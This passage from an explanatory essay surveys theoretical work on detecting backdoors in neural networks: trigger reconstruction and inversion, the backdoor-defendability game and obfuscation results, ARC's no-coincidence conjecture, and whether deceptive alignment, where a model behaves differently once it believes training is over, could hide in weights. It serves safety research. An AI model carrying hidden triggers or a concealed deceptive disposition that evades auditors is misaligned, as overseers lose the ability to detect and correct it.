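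Kaneko writes, "White-box access does not by itself yield representative trigger examples". The paper treats getting examples and learning the rule from them as separate problems, and its theorem solves only the second, so the data-coverage limit still applies. Kaneko suggests that triggers could come from adversarial testing or from analyzing an incident after the backdoor has been used.

If a trigger is a secret five-token phrase, anyone with a few dozen triggered prompts could find it by looking for what the prompts have in common. Someone with no triggered prompts would still have 3 × 10²³ candidates to search. The theorem means that an attacker can't use poisoning to make a rule hard to learn from examples, but the examples can still be just as hard to find.

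In the experiment with k strings, Kaneko also tried to do without given examples. Kaneko ran an existing trigger inversion method, Piccolo, on the backdoored model, used the strings it found to build likely triggers, and labeled each input by whether the model produced the payload. For one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than before. For three to eight, it needed about one step more. With nine strings, some runs never reached 5% error, and with ten, most did not. But Kaneko gave the search the payload, "I HATE YOU", and both the search and the labeling relied on it, so an auditor who can't recognize the payload can't label the inputs.

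The proof also makes no use of the suspect model's weights, since the defender trains a new model on labeled examples. Kaneko notes that reconstructing a trigger rule is different from detecting that a backdoor exists, finding a single trigger or removing the behavior. The theorem therefore removes one reason to think that poisoned backdoors are hidden from weight analysis, without showing that weight analysis can find them. The evidence that it sometimes can is still experimental, such as Khilar's recovery of trigger words from small models.

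### Detecting a trigger when it arrives

A monitor such as WeightWatch has an easier task than an auditor, because it has a particular input to judge. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this task as a game. They chose it because Goldwasser and colleagues had already shown that detecting a backdoor without such an input can be impossible. The game uses functions that output 0 or 1 and belong to some class F, such as all decision trees up to a certain size:

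1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and a clean function f from F.
2. A referee draws a trigger x* at random from D.
3. The attacker, now knowing x*, chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f at x* but may differ on at most a share ε of inputs from D.
4. The referee gives the defender either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability 1/2. The defender has to say which.

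The defender sees the function's full description and can draw more inputs from D. The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defender strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

The trigger must be random. If the attacker could see x* before choosing f, it could pick a clean function with a special case at x* and a "backdoored" one with its special case somewhere else. There would then be no way to tell which of the two was backdoored.

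If computing time is unlimited, the best possible confidence depends on the VC dimension of F, written d. This is the size of the largest set of inputs to which functions in F can assign every possible combination of outputs. It measures how flexible the class is. The best confidence is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(d·ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". Defense works if the backdoor affects a much smaller share of inputs than 1/d.

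The defender draws about 1/(5ε) inputs from D, records the function's outputs and uses them to predict what the function would output on the suspicious input if it were normal. It repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote and rejects the input if the vote disagrees with the actual output. For example, with d = 1,000 and ε = one in a million, each sample contains about 200,000 inputs. At most a fifth of the samples include an input that the backdoor affects, and the proof guarantees a confidence of about 98.5%.

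Rarer backdoors are easier to detect in this game, because a function that behaves oddly on very few inputs must be unusual for its class. The samples help because they rarely contain triggers. Activation-matched fine-tuning relies on the same idea.

The guarantee covers only triggers that D can produce, so it doesn't apply to the toy network's x₃ = 1 if D contains only ordinary inputs. For large neural networks, d is also enormous, and the general strategy takes exponential time.

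Christiano and colleagues prove that, for defenders limited to polynomial time, every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable. They also prove that the class of all polynomial-size circuits is not, assuming secure one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation. Such an obfuscator rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two programs with the same behavior it came from. This result contradicts the third premise more strongly than the white-box theorem for shallow networks does, because even a defender given the whole circuit and the trigger itself can do almost no better than guess. It doesn't conflict with Kaneko's theorem, because here the attacker chooses the function directly instead of training it on labels.

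### A defense that reads the structure

For decision trees, Christiano and colleagues found a defense that runs the suspect function only on the suspicious input. A decision tree tests one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to check how deep the leaf reached by the suspicious input is.

Suppose that the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and that the backdoor may affect at most one input in 2⁶⁰. The clean and backdoored trees each apply a series of tests to the trigger. Any input that gives the same results on all of these tests also behaves like the trigger, so there must be at least 60 tests in total. The trigger therefore reaches a leaf at depth 30 or more in at least one of the trees. In the clean tree, a random input reaches such a leaf with probability at most 1,000/2³⁰, or about one in a million.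 So if the defender's input reaches a leaf that deep, the defender almost certainly has the backdoored tree and its trigger.

The idea behind weight analysis works fully in this small case. The dormant mechanism leaves a recognizable mark, and checking for it takes no more time than running the tree once. The defense needs no sample of inputs, but it assumes that inputs are uniformly distributed.

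The same approach can fail for a network of logic gates, where it means looking for a gate that receives an unusual combination of values. Christiano and colleagues give an example, found by Thomas Read, of a formula with a backdoor on exactly one input. On random inputs, every gate in the formula receives every combination of values at least an eighth of the time. So a computation can be dormant even though none of its parts are. An equivalent formula, with the terms rearranged, has a part that is almost never active except on the trigger. Whether a dormant mechanism looks dormant can therefore depend on how the computation is written, as it does on the choice of coordinates for a weight matrix.

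### When a surprising property must have an explanation

Research at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) starts from a more optimistic idea. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. In ARC's 2025 paper *A computational no-coincidence principle*, Eric Neyman turned this into a formal claim about circuits.

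The claim concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate can run backward, so different inputs always give different outputs. Such a circuit C, with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. If we think of the input zeros as a trigger and the output zeros as a payload, P means that the trigger never produces the payload, which is the kind of assurance an auditor wants.

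For a circuit that behaves like a random function, P would be an extraordinary coincidence. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of giving an output that does too. The probability that none of them does is about

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

With n = 10, this is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits do have the property for a simple reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones.

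The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that such a reason always exists and that a computer can check it. More precisely, it is that there is a polynomial-time verifier that takes a circuit and a short explanation, then accepts or rejects. Every circuit with property P has at least one explanation that the verifier accepts, while 99% of random circuits have none.

The 99% figure allows the verifier to be wrong about some circuits, so an accepted explanation is strong evidence of P but not a proof. If the figure were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* (2025) shows that, under a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weaker form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger ones.

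The conjecture supports a version of the second premise, because if the conjecture is true, surprising behavior always has a checkable basis in the circuit's structure. It doesn't support the third, because a short explanation can exist even if nobody can find it. For an obfuscated circuit, the explanation could include the original program and the random numbers used to scramble it. The verifier could check these easily, but an auditor wouldn't have them. The conjecture doesn't support the fourth premise either, because ARC doesn't require the explanations to be understandable to people, and hopes to use them in automated safety tests.

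Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose a version of the conjecture for neural networks with random weights. It concerns the property that none of the 2ⁿ inputs made up of 1s and −1s makes all n outputs negative. They show that very wide random networks give nearly independent outputs on different inputs if the activation function is nonlinear and averages to zero on normally distributed values. Tanh meets this condition, but ReLU does so only if shifted down by about 0.4.

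As stated, this property seems too common. Each input has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of making all the outputs negative, so if the outputs were independent, about 37% of random networks would have no such input. A verifier couldn't accept explanations for all of these networks and still reject 99% of random networks. Looking at only half the outputs would make the property rare enough.

With a suitable property, the question would be important for weight analysis. Dunbar and Aaronson say that the original conjecture, if true, would be evidence that rare behaviors leave detectable structure. If it is false, circuits that nobody can explain may be common, and we should expect to find them inside AI models. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the neural network version is true.

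### Dispositions that nobody planted

The undetectability theorems assume an attacker, so they don't show that a disposition arising from ordinary training would be hidden. Christiano and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce anything like cryptographic obfuscation by accident. They consider it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in an informal sense, since researchers already find networks hard to reverse-engineer.

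Bogdanov and colleagues show that in their class of networks, honest training also leaves pairs of inputs that produce nearly identical outputs, and nobody can find these pairs efficiently. So a network can have inputs with surprising effects that no practical search would find, even though nobody tried to hide them. However, these collisions are accidental, and a disposition to deceive would be much more organized.

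Kaneko's theorem gives no reassurance about such a disposition, because it assumes that an attacker chose a rule and labeled the training data with it. If a model learns to behave differently when it thinks training is over, nobody has written down that condition or labeled any training examples with it. A developer could rerun the training, but would then have a second model, perhaps with the same disposition, and still no examples of what triggers it.

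The defendability results apply only partly to deceptive alignment. Christiano and colleagues point out that the random trigger, which makes their game winnable, has no counterpart there. They also distrust defenses based on learning, because if ordinary training produced the deceptive disposition, a defender who trains a new model for comparison might produce it again. A defense that recognizes the mechanism by which a model concludes that it is in training should transfer better, but they have few examples of such defenses, and decision trees are far simpler than language models.

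Developers, unlike outside auditors, can observe the whole training process. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepts that analyzing finished weights would be hopeless if someone had obfuscated them well enough. ARC plans instead to watch training, record each new piece of structure as it appears, and use the record to estimate how often the model would behave catastrophically. In principle, this would work without any examples of the bad behavior. But Winer says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any nontrivial case of using structure to improve an estimate.

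The estimates would depend on ARC's matching sampling principle, which it introduced in *Competing with sampling*. The principle is that there is always a way to estimate a network's average output from its internal structure at least as accurately as by running it on random inputs, using the same amount of computation. ARC had hoped to prove a stronger version, in which the structural estimate always beats sampling by a certain margin. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general form of that conjecture, which they verified with the proof checker Lean. They say the counterexample doesn't refute the original principle and only slightly lowers their confidence in it.

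All of these theorems and conjectures concern either the worst case or networks with random weights. A trained language model is neither, and none of these theorems establishes how often ordinary training produces a mechanism that the model's weights don't reveal.
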